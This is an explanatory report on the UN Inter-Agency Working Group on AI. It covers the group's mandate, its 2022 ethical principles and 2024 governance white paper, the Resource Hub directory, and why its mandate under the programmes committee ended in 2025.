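# The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI: Mandate, Outputs and Effect on Coordination

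## What the working group was and what it was asked to do

The Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI) is a forum in which UN organisations coordinate their work on AI. A committee of senior UN officials created it in October 2020 and chose the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) to lead it. Over the next five years, the group wrote ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and a white paper on AI governance, and helped build a public directory of UN projects. The committee ended the group's mandate in October 2025, and the group has continued since then as a stand-alone body. Its members are UN organisations, not governments, and it does not regulate AI.

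### Why the UN system needs coordination

The "UN system" is a collection of legally separate organisations. Specialised agencies such as ITU, UNESCO and the World Health Organization each have their own founding treaty, budget and governing body of member states. The Secretary-General cannot order any of them to drop a project or adopt a rule, and some governments want to keep it that way. In May 2025 one delegation on the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination, the member-state committee that reviews UN programmes, stressed that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on an organisation without its governing body's consent, according to the committee's *Draft report* (2025).

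Coordination therefore depends on agreement. The heads of the organisations meet twice a year in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which the Secretary-General chairs. Two committees of senior officials work under the board. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP, the programmes committee) handles policy coherence, and the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM, the management committee) handles how UN organisations run themselves, including their own use of AI. Members of the programmes committee have authority from their executive heads to take decisions. But the UN Chief Executives Board's *Updated terms of reference of the High-level Committee on Programmes* (2021) requires the committee to stay within the founding instruments of each member organisation.

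An organisation that objects to a strategy of the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) can opt out, as the International Monetary Fund did when the CEB endorsed one on AI in 2019. The Fund cited the scope of its mandate and its legal status. The only record of this is a footnote on the first page of the CEB's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019).

From early 2024, two inter-agency groups had some claim on the question of how UN organisations should use AI. The working group, which sat under the programmes committee, had written ethical principles for this internal use in 2022. In October 2023 the two committees jointly decided to set up a task force under the management committee, and the UN Chief Executives Board's *Terms of Reference* (2024) gives its mission as a system-wide framework for the use of AI inside the UN.

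"Fragmentation" is the usual word for the trouble that follows when many independent organisations take up a new technology at once. It covers three separate problems, which the following invented cases illustrate:

- Duplicated projects. Two agencies in the same country each hire a contractor to build a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about crop disease, and neither knows about the other's.
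- Inconsistent guidance. A ministry of education asks whether software may mark school exams. One agency's handbook advises that a teacher check every mark, while another's accepts spot checks.
- Overlapping coordination bodies. Three inter-agency groups each ask an agency's only AI specialist to fill in a survey of its AI projects, in three different formats.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. A directory can reveal duplicated projects, but it will not reconcile two handbooks. A new coordinating group might reconcile the handbooks but also send out a fourth survey.

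### How two lines of work became one group

The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) took up AI, cyberspace and biotechnology in November 2017, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Under the CEB's programmes committee, ITU then coordinated a strategy on "capacity development", the UN's term for helping countries acquire the infrastructure, data, skills and laws they need. ITU commissioned a background paper from the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University. The committee approved the strategy in April 2019, and the CEB endorsed it the following month.

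This 2019 road map contains nine commitments and thirty measures, and emphasizes the "bottom billion", meaning people in extreme poverty in low- and middle-income countries. The drafters sorted the measures by how well anyone understood the effects of AI. They put broadband and retraining under "high certainty", and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under relaxed rules, under "high uncertainty".

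A few measures concerned the UN itself, such as annual surveys of AI knowledge across the system and small joint pilot projects among several agencies. All the measures were optional ones that the UN system "may consider pursuing", and the drafters left the choice of metrics and interested agencies to a later implementation plan.

By October 2020, ITU had compared existing AI initiatives with the road map and found gaps. It attributed these to causes including a lack of inter-agency coordination, limited resources and uncertainty about the technology's direction, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fortieth session* (2020).

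Meanwhile, a second line of work had begun on ethics. In November 2019 UNESCO's member states asked the organization to prepare a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding global standard that they adopted two years later. Twelve UN entities, led by UNESCO, drafted joint comments on the text for the programmes committee. They also proposed an inter-agency working group on the ethics of AI, which UNESCO could coordinate.

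When the committee discussed the proposal in July 2020, members liked the idea of a group but disagreed about its scope. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) lists the options they raised. The group could cover only AI ethics, or also cover other AI issues such as privacy and environmental effects. It could cover the ethics of other new technologies, such as biotechnology and neurotechnology, or digital issues in general, including internet connectivity.

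On 1 October 2020 the committee approved a working group on AI as a whole, to be led jointly by UNESCO and ITU, and asked the two agencies to draft its terms of reference. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, described the aim as combining the "ethical and technological pillars" of the UN. ITU argued that merging the two lines of work would make both more efficient.

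Joint leadership by ITU and UNESCO fitted what each agency does. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, writes technical standards and helps developing countries with networks and digital policy. In a slide presentation, it counted around 100 AI-related standards among more than 4,000 in force. UNESCO works on education, science and culture, and was already drafting the global text on AI ethics. Each agency already led one of the committee's two AI workstreams, so the arrangement also let both keep a leading role.

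In the October discussion, members asked the new group to avoid duplication by aligning itself with the Internet Governance Forum, the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, and the Secretary-General's Road Map for Digital Cooperation and data strategy. Some also wanted it to align with the UN's statistical bodies. Because the field already had several coordinators, the working group's value would depend partly on whether it replaced any of their work or only added to it.

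The group was also supposed to be temporary. The committee's 2021 rules require its working groups to be "time-bound", and the CEB later applied the same term to this one, but the October 2020 decision contains no end date. The group ran for four years before the committee gave it a twelve-month limit.

### The four tasks

The working group approved its terms of reference at its first meeting in March 2021, and the programmes committee then endorsed them. The group aimed to "enhance UN system-wide policy coherence and programmatic coordination on AI", according to the UN Chief Executives Board's page *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, which also summarises the four tasks in the terms of reference.

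One of the group's tasks was to help UN organisations exchange information. At first it did this mostly through meetings, such as one in June 2022, when members met in Geneva and online to hear about the progress of each workstream. The most substantial product of this work was the Resource Hub, which came at the end. The UN Chief Executives Board (2026) says this searchable directory lists more than 700 AI initiatives at more than 50 UN entities.

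The group also had to strengthen the UN's internal capacity, which included work on procurement. UN entities buy most of their AI systems from outside developers, so the terms of purchase matter more than their own programmers' work. In July 2022, the group's co-leads told the programmes committee that they were preparing procurement guidelines with the management committee's network of purchasing officials and with outside partners. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2022) describes that work as still in progress.

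The group was also asked to "complement and contribute to" existing efforts. The clearest example is the white paper, which the group offered to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel appointed by the Secretary-General. The joint UN comments on UNESCO's ethics recommendation came from an earlier drafting team, although ITU's slides list them among the group's collaborative efforts. The secretary of the programmes committee submitted those comments on 28 August 2020, about five weeks before the committee created the group.

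The last task was for agencies to cooperate when helping member states build capacity. ITU's slides mention a toolkit for small and medium-sized enterprises and tools for countries to assess their readiness for AI. More recently, the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence has mapped the training programmes, fellowships and mentoring schemes that UN bodies offer to member states. Governments had requested this in the outcome document of their twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society.

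These tasks are broad enough that almost any joint activity on AI would fall under one of them. The terms of reference therefore also required a workplan with deliverables, timelines and performance metrics, which outsiders could have used to check the group's progress. The group met in September 2021 to develop one, according to the *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* page of the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB). That page lists workstreams on ethics and human rights, capacity development, procurement, education, justice, industry and foresight, each with its own lead. The CEB gives no schedule or metrics there or in its closing summary of the group, so readers of its account can list what the group produced but cannot compare it with what the group had promised.

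### Powers, resources and size

Any UN entity could join the group under its terms of reference. Each member named a senior focal point, and the group met mainly online and reported to the programmes committee. It had no power to bind anyone. Its drafts went to the programmes committee for approval and then to the CEB for endorsement. Each organisation then had to put the endorsed text into effect through its own rules and governing body.

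Under the programmes committee's 2021 rules, lead agencies guide the implementation of a finished product. The committee "may" review how organisations are carrying it out, and its secretariat helps with "light follow-up processes" if the lead agencies ask for them. For the working group, this meant that ITU and UNESCO had to encourage their peers to apply guidance they had helped to write, and there was no sanction for a peer that did nothing.

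The committee also limited what the group could take on. In October 2024 the co-chairs presented a plan for the following year, and members wanted it narrower. Inger Andersen, who chaired the committee, concluded that the group should concentrate on policy coherence and leave operational matters to other forums, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024). Members made the same point about activities that involved engagement with governments. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth task, because helping member states build capacity is difficult without dealing with them. In practice the group could map and align what agencies offered, while the agencies did the training.

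The two lead agencies, ITU and UNESCO, funded the working group. Under the 2021 rules, lead agencies are expected to find "capacity and resources" for their workstreams, individually or together. At the October 2024 session Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, repeated that ITU and UNESCO would provide dedicated resources, and he invited other members to contribute. The committee's report of the session does not give a budget or staff numbers. The two agencies also serve jointly as the group's secretariat. The group's output therefore depended heavily on how much the two agencies, each answerable to its own governing body, chose to spend on it.

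Official counts of the group's membership differ. The group's 2024 *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* gives "over 40" entities, the CEB's page on AI gives "nearly 50", and ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* page gives "over 50". Membership was open, so growth could account for the rise from the white paper's figure. Growth explains less of the difference between the two web pages, because both describe the group after its mandate under the programmes committee had ended.

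## The guidance it wrote: the 2022 ethical principles and the 2024 white paper

The 2022 ethical principles guide UN organisations in their own use of AI. The 2024 white paper sets out which UN institutions and legal texts could help govern AI beyond the UN.

### The ten principles

The principles are based on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO wrote that text for states, so the working group had to adapt it for organisations that buy and run AI systems themselves. UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology led the drafting, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations* (2022). The programmes committee approved the text in July 2022, and the Board endorsed it in September.

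Two of the ten principles concern whether to use AI. An organisation should do no harm and should have a defined purpose for which AI is necessary and proportionate. Four cover the system itself: safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, and privacy and data protection. The other four are about people's control over it: human autonomy and oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, and inclusion and participation.

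Suppose an aid agency wants software to rank families for cash grants. Under the principles, it should first ask whether a simpler method would work. If it goes ahead, it should check whether the software unfairly ranks some groups lower, tell applicants that an algorithm was used, and make sure staff can overrule the ranking.

The principles are meant for every organisation in the UN system, but like the group's other texts they are not binding, and no organisation has to report on how it applies them. Guy Ryder, who then chaired the programmes committee, told members before they approved the text that follow-up policies would be "critical", according to the UN Chief Executives Board. The working group expected common principles to make it easier for agencies to share data and work together on AI systems, presumably because an agency has less to recheck when its partner has already applied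 the same tests.

There is little direct evidence of uptake of the principles. The World Food Programme welcomed them at once, calling them "groundbreaking" and saying it expected them to bring greater certainty to its work on food security (WFP, 2022). Its statement did not commit it to any specific action.

A survey that the working group ran in autumn 2023, about a year after the endorsement, gives a better indication. Of the 45 UN entities that replied, 37 were using AI or exploring it. The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) reports that 76 per cent of those 37, or about 28, had internal guidelines on AI. The published results do not show how many of the 28 had drawn on the ten principles, or how many had written their guidelines before the principles existed.

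Later guidance came mostly from other bodies. During 2024 the management committee's task force was preparing a model AI policy and planned to finish it by October, according to the UN Chief Executives Board (2024). The UN Innovation Network's *Framework for a Model Policy on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* is meant to make agencies' policies more consistent while allowing for their different mandates. The UN's network of evaluation offices, UNEG (2025), then published its own ethical principles for using AI in evaluations. A specialised code like this can apply general principles to a particular job, but it also gives staff another text to reconcile with the others.

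The working group missed an obvious chance to promote its principles when it recommended in the white paper that UN entities adopt or update internal AI policies. It referred them to the task force's work and did not mention the principles. It also left the principles out of the paper's list of UN instruments, although the list includes other internal texts, such as UNICEF's policy on personal data protection.

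### From Copenhagen to Santiago

The white paper began at a joint session of the programmes and management committees in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023. Inger Andersen and Catherine Pollard, who chaired the two committees, led the session, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). Alongside the internal task force, the committees commissioned a study of the existing UN institutions and legal frameworks that could serve international AI governance.

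The Secretary-General formed his Advisory Body that same month, and it was due to produce a draft report by the end of the year, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Summary of Deliberations* (2024). To fit that timetable, the committees asked the working group for an initial draft by the same deadline and a full draft by March.

In early October, the group started reading the literature and sent a survey to 57 UN entities. Forty-five replied, and the group then chose ten of them for video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, favouring those with relevant experience and detailed answers. It showed early survey results to the CEB on 9 November and preliminary findings to the Advisory Body's co-chairs in December.

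The group worked quickly, but it relied largely on UN entities' descriptions of their own instruments. It read outside research, including a proposal by Robert Trager and others for certifying how countries regulate civilian AI, but it surveyed and interviewed only UN entities. It did not interview governments or companies that had used the instruments.

The framing may have softened during drafting. Slides by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, list the draft's second part as "Institutional models that could inform an architecture for global AI governance". In the final version, that part covers "institutional functions" and its title no longer includes "architecture". The change could be ordinary editing, though the architecture was also the most contested question before the Advisory Body.

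The programmes committee discussed the full draft in New York on 11 and 12 March 2024. Members strongly supported it, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024). They wanted more attention to the effects of AI on peace, financial stability, decent work, shipping and gender equality, several of which fall to a particular agency. They also called for more training of UN staff, who would have to advise governments, and for a clearer view of how global and regional rules fit together. The report contains no objections, but it attributes few comments to named members, so it would be a poor guide to any disagreement.

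The committee approved the paper in March, subject to final changes from members, which may be why some accounts date the approval to 16 April. The working group dated its advance version 2 May, the first day of the Santiago session at which the CEB endorsed the paper. The official UN edition followed in August.

### Sorting the instruments

The first part of the white paper is an inventory of the "over 50 laws and instruments" that survey respondents identified. The working group sorted these by how closely they relate to AI. Some are about AI itself, such as UNESCO's Recommendation and the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health, while others cover related subjects such as data protection and copyright.

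The largest category is general law that was not written with AI in mind but could apply to it. In 2019, for example, the UN's committee on children's rights adopted guidelines on child sexual abuse material that encourage states to cover "representations of non-existing children" in their laws. The guidelines do not mention AI, but the working group considered this wording directly relevant to deepfakes.

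The group also looked for negotiating lessons in agreements on other global problems. It attributed the success of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer partly to its narrow target, since governments could agree to replace particular chemicals in refrigerators. For AI, the group suggested starting with specific uses, such as climate modelling, and keeping them separate from commercial and military ones.

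The full list in the annex has 72 entries. The working group marked 25 as legally binding, mostly on states that have ratified them, and none of those 25 is about AI itself. So in 2024, the UN's only binding law on AI was a set of older or more general agreements that someone would have to interpret and apply to AI.

The totals are otherwise a weak measure, because they depend on what each agency chose to submit. One entry covers more than 100 ITU standards. The UN Industrial Development Organization, alone or with partners, has eleven entries, including a guide to lean manufacturing, while the World Health Organization has three. The annex also marks the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction as binding, although it is voluntary. The working group did warn that it was not classifying the instruments legally or judging their quality.

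### Four functions, and what aviation can teach

In the second part the working group asked what international institutions would need to do about AI, and which existing bodies already do something similar. It named four functions:

| Function | Institutions studied |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The UN's climate panel (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart |
| Building political consensus and setting norms | ITU, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization and the UN Environment Programme |
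| Coordinating regulation, monitoring and enforcement | The UN agencies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and shipping |
| Spreading the technology and the capacity to use it | The physics laboratory CERN, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the UN Development Programme |

Proposals for an international AI agency often cite bodies in the third row, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) shows how these bodies work. Its member states elect a council, which adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority. A state must comply unless it registers disapproval or notifies ICAO of how its own practices differ. Airlines and manufacturers can comment on a draft but have no vote. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation but cannot punish a state that fails.

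The pressure to comply comes from other governments. The United States, for instance, can keep flights that do not meet ICAO standards out of its airspace. Many countries have also written the standards into their own laws. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to comply.

The UN Chief Executives Board gives two reasons why the aviation safety system would not transfer easily to AI. First, governments spent decades agreeing on the safety criteria an aircraft must meet before it may fly. They have no such agreement on AI, and companies release new systems at a record rate. Second, AI is harder to inspect, because an aircraft is a single large object that has to land somewhere, whereas people can copy an open-source model, shrink it and run it on a laptop.

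The working group thought more modest features were worth borrowing: how many auditors such a system needs, what skills and checklists they use, how states vote on a standard, and what happens after a failed audit. It also noted that a new international standard can take several years to introduce, test and adopt. Elsewhere in the paper, it saw "a case" for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk AI, with a separate approach for each sector, but it did not say which body should run this. On existential risks from AI, it said only that the UN's role needed further deliberation.

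The third part of the paper gives examples of how UN bodies consult outsiders, plan ahead and act quickly. Some are useful answers to the complaint about slow standards. ITU can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks through a fast-track procedure. Amendments to the Maritime Labour Convention can take effect without a new round of ratification, though states can opt out.

### What the paper recommended

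The working group made six general recommendations to the UN system and the Advisory Body. It recommended basing AI governance on international law, including human rights law, and using the UN's existing institutions and expertise. It also recommended fitting rules to the characteristics of different AI systems and implementing them through several linked functions. Finally, it advised building on current initiatives and connecting AI governance with data governance.

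Nine specific recommendations were for the UN system alone:

- present all UN tools and instruments on AI as one "toolbox" for governments and others;
- map the principles and technical content of existing instruments in a taxonomy, and give guidance on using them;
- adopt or update internal AI policies, building on the task force's work;
- support and link the existing AI observatories, which publish information on national policies and good practice;
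- use existing expert networks to build consensus and share news of technical developments;
- hire and develop AI experts within the UN;
- set up "sandboxes" where interested parties can develop and test ways of assessing AI risks;
- build foresight into the UN's work on technology;
- invest in talent, data, computing power, and the capacity to regulate and procure AI.

None of the nine has a named lead organisation, a deadline or a budget. The advice on internal policies comes closest to assigning work, because each entity can write its own and the task force was already preparing a model policy. The toolbox needed a coordinator, since no single agency could assemble it from its own material.

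### An inventory more than a division of labour

The white paper's main strength as a coordination tool is that it put the agencies' work in one place. An official at one agency could look up what the others had written about children, policing or health data. Before March 2024, that would have meant searching dozens of websites or the ITU-led annual report on UN activities in AI, which concentrates on projects.

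The working group did not assign roles among agencies, rank their mandates or identify overlaps. Its 2024 white paper reported, for example, that UNESCO was piloting an assessment of countries' readiness for AI in a first group of 50 countries. The UN Development Programme had carried out its own AI readiness assessment in three countries and planned to extend it to 35 more in 2024. The second assessment differs somewhat because it concentrates on government as a user and promoter of AI, and it builds on UNESCO's Recommendation. Still, the paper does not address whether a ministry needs both. When the programmes committee discussed follow-up in October 2024, one suggestion was to align the readiness tools across UN entities, according to the UN Chief Executives Board.

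The recommendation on the toolbox has the same gap. The working group advised the UN to build on its "more impactful initiatives" but had not compared them, so readers could not tell which these were. An agency whose handbook duplicated another's could endorse the recommendation without giving anything up.

The paper sets out something like a division of labour only for cybersecurity. ITU helps countries build technical defences, the Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, the human rights bodies handle rights, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs covers the conduct of states. The working group offered this as a lesson for AI but did not draw up a similar division of labour for it.

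The committees had commissioned only an analysis of what already existed, on a tight schedule, for an outside panel. A paper that told agencies to withdraw from a subject would also have been hard to pass through a committee made up of those agencies. That membership helps explain why the 2024 white paper favours spreading AI governance across existing bodies, when outside experts were proposing new ones. The preference may be right, but the people who expressed it had an interest in the outcome.

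Committee members wanted to go further than the draft. They thought the toolbox should bring together and harmonise initiatives, avoid duplication and rationalise future work, according to the UN Chief Executives Board. They left the paper's analysis unchanged and asked the working group for a separate proposal on coordination.

### Influence on the Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

In October 2024 the working group's co-chairs, representing ITU and UNESCO, told the programmes committee that the group's work had been "crucial in shaping the discussions" of the Advisory Body and had contributed to the Global Digital Compact. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO added that the Advisory Body's final report contained "rich references" to UN instruments, based on the white paper's analysis. The UN Chief Executives Board recorded these statements as the co-chairs' own account.

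The Advisory Body had access to the material. Besides the preliminary findings of December 2023, it was to receive the finished paper from the committee's secretariat. One of its members, Philip Thigo, also joined the committee's March session by video, where committee members urged the Body to draw on the draft. The working group, in turn, took account of seven functions from the Advisory Body's interim report when it chose its own four.

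The final report supports the claim less than the co-chairs' words suggest. The executive summary of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, does not cite the white paper in its case for a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a standards exchange. A footnote in the summary matches UN agencies to subjects, such as ITU to standards and UNESCO to ethics, much as the white paper does. The Advisory Body could have taken these pairings from the paper or from the agencies' published mandates. Both texts treat the IPCC as a model for scientific advice, but the working group had noted that proposals based on the IPCC were already circulating.

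On institutions, the working group favoured building on existing networks, while the Advisory Body found coordination within the UN system lacking and proposed a new AI office in the Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General.

The white paper's effect on the Global Digital Compact is harder still to trace, because member states negotiated the compact and many organisations lobbied them. The compact's paragraph on a new coordinating office calls for work with "existing mechanisms", which could include the working group, but does not name it. In the October 2024 discussion, neither co-chair identified a recommendation or clause that the white paper had changed.

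## The last year under the programmes committee and what followed

### The October 2024 review

The programmes committee discussed the working group's future in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024. The co-chairs, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and Tomas Lamanauskas of ITU, presented the coordination proposal that members had requested in March. The proposal covered twelve months, and Lamanauskas described it as transitional. Two weeks earlier, member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, but had not yet settled how to carry it out.

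According to the UN Chief Executives Board, the proposal took up several of the white paper's recommendations, including the toolbox, the taxonomies of guidance, and AI and foresight skills inside the UN. The co-chairs also wanted agencies to work together more on capacity-building, in line with the 2019 road map, and to strengthen links with other inter-agency bodies. They planned to involve outsiders through existing events, the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI and the AI for Good summit.

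Members wanted a shorter list, confined to policy coherence, that the group could finish in a year. But they also proposed adding a map of skills in capacity-building, ethical guidelines for humanitarian work, a search for sectors that lacked guidance, and a closer look at data. Most supported the toolbox, taxonomies and sandboxes but asked for more detail. Inger Andersen, the committee's chair, suggested that the group might also revisit the 2019 road map.

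The other difficulty was the new office envisaged in paragraph 72 of the Compact, which would help coordinate digital work across the UN system. Members asked how the group's plan would relate to it. Ramos replied that the activities would fit in with the discussions on the Compact, and Lamanauskas promised to work with UN partners. They could say little more, because the Secretary-General was leading the follow-up to the Compact outside the committee. Members extended the group for 12 months and told the co-chairs to consult further and return with a revised plan.

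According to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), the General Assembly decided on 24 December 2024 to turn the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which began work on 1 January 2025. The new office, which started before the plan appeared, describes itself as the "system-wide focal point" for these technologies. Its remit is wider than the working group's, since it covers all digital technology and deals with governments and companies, but both are meant to coordinate UN agencies on AI.

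The committee approved the revised plan in March 2025, after two rounds of consultation. Agreeing the plan had taken about five of the twelve months, which left the group about six to carry it out before the final report was due at the beginning of October. Some of the work did not have to wait for approval, because the group's main product drew on a yearly catalogue of UN projects on AI that ITU was already compiling.

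### The Resource Hub

That product was the UN AI Resource Hub, a public online directory that runs on ITU's AI for Good platform. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), ITU and UNESCO built it. It opened on 15 December 2025, ten weeks after the committee ended the group's mandate.

Visitors to the UN AI Resource Hub can filter its entries by sector, region or theme, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* (2025). One entry describes how the World Food Programme uses AI to estimate where people's diets lack vitamins and minerals. Another covers a pilot study that uses satellite images to monitor mining sites in South Africa and Lesotho. Each entry has fields for the project's start date, maturity, partners and beneficiaries, and for results such as the number of people trained or policies changed.

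The Hub's taxonomy gives all of these entries a common set of labels for the type of activity (training, research or regulatory guidance, for example), the Sustainable Development Goals it serves and its technical approach. Common labels make duplicates easier to find. Two agencies that are each building a chatbot for farmers may describe their projects differently, but if both choose the same labels, one search should find both projects.

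The directory depends on what agencies put into it. The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence accepts entries only from people with an official UN email address, and only they can see the name of a project's contact person. ITU presents the Hub as a service for governments and researchers as well as UN staff, but a health ministry official who finds a relevant project there has to look elsewhere for a contact.

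Errors are also hard for a reader to spot. The UN AI Resource Hub's *Browse Activities* page lists a training project under the Food and Agriculture Organization, although according to its description ITU's standards bureau launched it. Its region labels are Africa and Europe with the Commonwealth of Independent States, but the countries named are Sri Lanka and Peru. This could be a joint project with wide coverage, or someone may have filled in the form wrongly. Self-submitted entries need an editor to check such discrepancies, although one odd record does not show that the rest are unreliable.

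The co-chairs told the committee in October 2025 that the Hub would have more than 700 initiatives, and ITU gave a figure of over 750 at the launch. By the end of March 2026 the total was over 800, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping. ITU took an inventory of more than 100 of its own AI activities in 2025 and credits this with improving the Hub's quality. The entries also vary in kind, and one of them, a report on privacy by a UN special rapporteur, is not a project in the usual sense.

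For ITU's inventory, staff assessed each activity for priority, risk and funding, and considered whether to expand, keep or end it. The Hub has no field for such assessments, so a user who finds five similar training courses cannot tell which to choose or which an agency should drop.

ITU has said that a generative AI interface will come next. A separate portal on digital cooperation, which includes AI governance among its themes, opened in the same month as the Hub. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* describes the portal as a way to find gaps and overlaps, which is also a purpose of the Hub. Agencies may now have two directories to keep up to date.

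### From the proposal to the results

Set against the co-chairs' original list, the results are uneven:

| Proposed in October 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A toolbox of the UN's AI instruments and guidance | The Hub, which lists guidance among other activities but does not compare or reconcile it |
| Taxonomies of policy and technical guidance | A taxonomy for labelling the activities in the Hub |
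| Closer cooperation on capacity-building | Training schemes listed in the Hub, and a separate map of them after the mandate ended |
| AI skills and sandboxes inside the UN | A sandbox and training academy from the UN's computing centre |

In the white paper, the group had wanted a taxonomy that mapped the requirements of existing instruments, so that a reader could see, for instance, which ones deal with deepfakes and what governments must do under each. The Hub's taxonomy is a different kind, though the two are easy to confuse. Its labels can identify a document as regulatory guidance but cannot show what the document requires.

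Another organisation, the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides shared IT services to UN bodies, supplied much of the help for UN staff. In mid-2025 it announced a sandbox, where staff can test AI systems and reuse approved data and models, and an academy, which trains them according to their jobs (UNICC, *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment*, 2025). This fits the committee's wish that the working group leave operations to others.

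Counting every missing item as a failure would be unfair, because members had told the group to do less. The revised plan would be a better standard, but the committee's April 2025 report mentions the plan's approval without describing its contents. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026) names only the Hub as the group's product for 2025.

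### Why the mandate ended

The decision not to renew the group came from above the committee. While members were considering the revised plan, the Secretary-General, as chair of the CEB, advised that since the Compact had led to new mechanisms, it was logical to work through ODET and a working group on digital technologies. The digital technologies group was part of the arrangements for carrying out the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is attached. He also noted that the AI working group was time-bound and had an internal focus.

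Andersen told the committee in April 2025 that the mandate would end in the autumn, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-ninth session* (2025). She expected coordination on AI to continue in a sub-group of the digital technologies group, which ITU and UNESCO would continue to lead, now jointly with ODET, an office of the Secretariat.

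The time limit is the weaker of the two explanations. The committee's rules required its groups to be temporary, and at the Madrid session it had closed two others, on future generations and on data governance. But those two had completed their tasks, whereas members wanted the work on AI to continue. The UN Chief Executives Board now links the end of the mandate to the delivery of the ethical principles and the white paper. Both were finished by May 2024, before the committee extended the group, so they cannot explain why the mandate ended in October 2025.

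The group's internal focus became a bigger obstacle as governments began to give it work. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set out how two new bodies would operate: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that the resolution asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and named the working group as a body to draw on. Helping them is an awkward job for a group meant only to coordinate among UN agencies, because both bodies answer to governments.

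At the committee's next session, in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025, Lamanauskas and Max Kendrick of UNESCO presented the final report. They proposed that the group continue as a stand-alone mechanism outside the committee, with new terms of reference that they would develop in consultation with UN organisations. Members strongly supported the proposal and wanted the group's work to complement that of ODET, the computing centre and the Internet Governance Forum.

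The committee's formal decision was narrower than the discussion. It took note of the final report and ended the mandate, but did not set up the new body or name anyone to oversee it, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). The Board also did not explain how a stand-alone body would fit with the sub-group Andersen described six months earlier. The Secretary-General had recommended using the new channels, and the co-chairs' proposal also kept the old one open.

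Moving work out of the committee was not unusual. At the same session, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime presented a common approach to organised crime, which a task team had written in a year. The office planned to put the approach into practice through a separate coordination mechanism, which it would lead with rotating co-chairs. ITU and UNESCO stayed in charge of the work on AI.

### Closed or continuing

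Official accounts of the group differ. The UN Chief Executives Board dates it "2020-2025" and describes it in the past tense, while ITU describes a group entering its sixth year that has become a "stable institutional coordination mechanism". Both can be right, because the group's mandate from the committee ended but its name, lead agencies and membership carried on. Still, a reader who sees only one account could easily be misled. In March 2026 ITU told its Council, its governing body between main conferences, about the transition without mentioning that the committee had ended the mandate. ITU's April report, *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026), covers both the transition and the end of the mandate.

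Neither these reports nor ITU's page about the group contains the new terms of reference or names a body to which the group answers. ITU reports on the group to its own Council as part of its work on AI, and its *AI for Good Member States Briefing* (2026) lists the group within the agency's standards and policy portfolio. This gives ITU's member states some view of the group, but it does not give the other UN organisations a chance to question its plans as they did in Madrid.

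This weakens the case for a standing body, but there are still good reasons to have one. The Hub will go out of date if nobody maintains it. Governments also keep asking for coordination on AI, and a group that closes every few years would have to rebuild its network of contacts each time. The Secretary-General made a similar argument for ODET, whose work on emerging technologies he called an "ongoing function". *Digital Governance Needs the IGF*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objects that an office created to carry out the Compact should close when that job is done. It puts the office's budget at $6 million to $10 million for 2025 and 2026.

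The working group costs much less than an office, but its meetings and surveys still take up specialists' time across the system. That matters more when money is short, and in April 2025 committee members described cutting posts and closing premises. A time limit also forces a group to set priorities. With twelve months left, the working group concentrated on one practical tool, after years of spreading its work across seven workstreams. The white paper was also written to a tight deadline. However, the ethical principles did not need a time limit, and the Hub missed its deadline.

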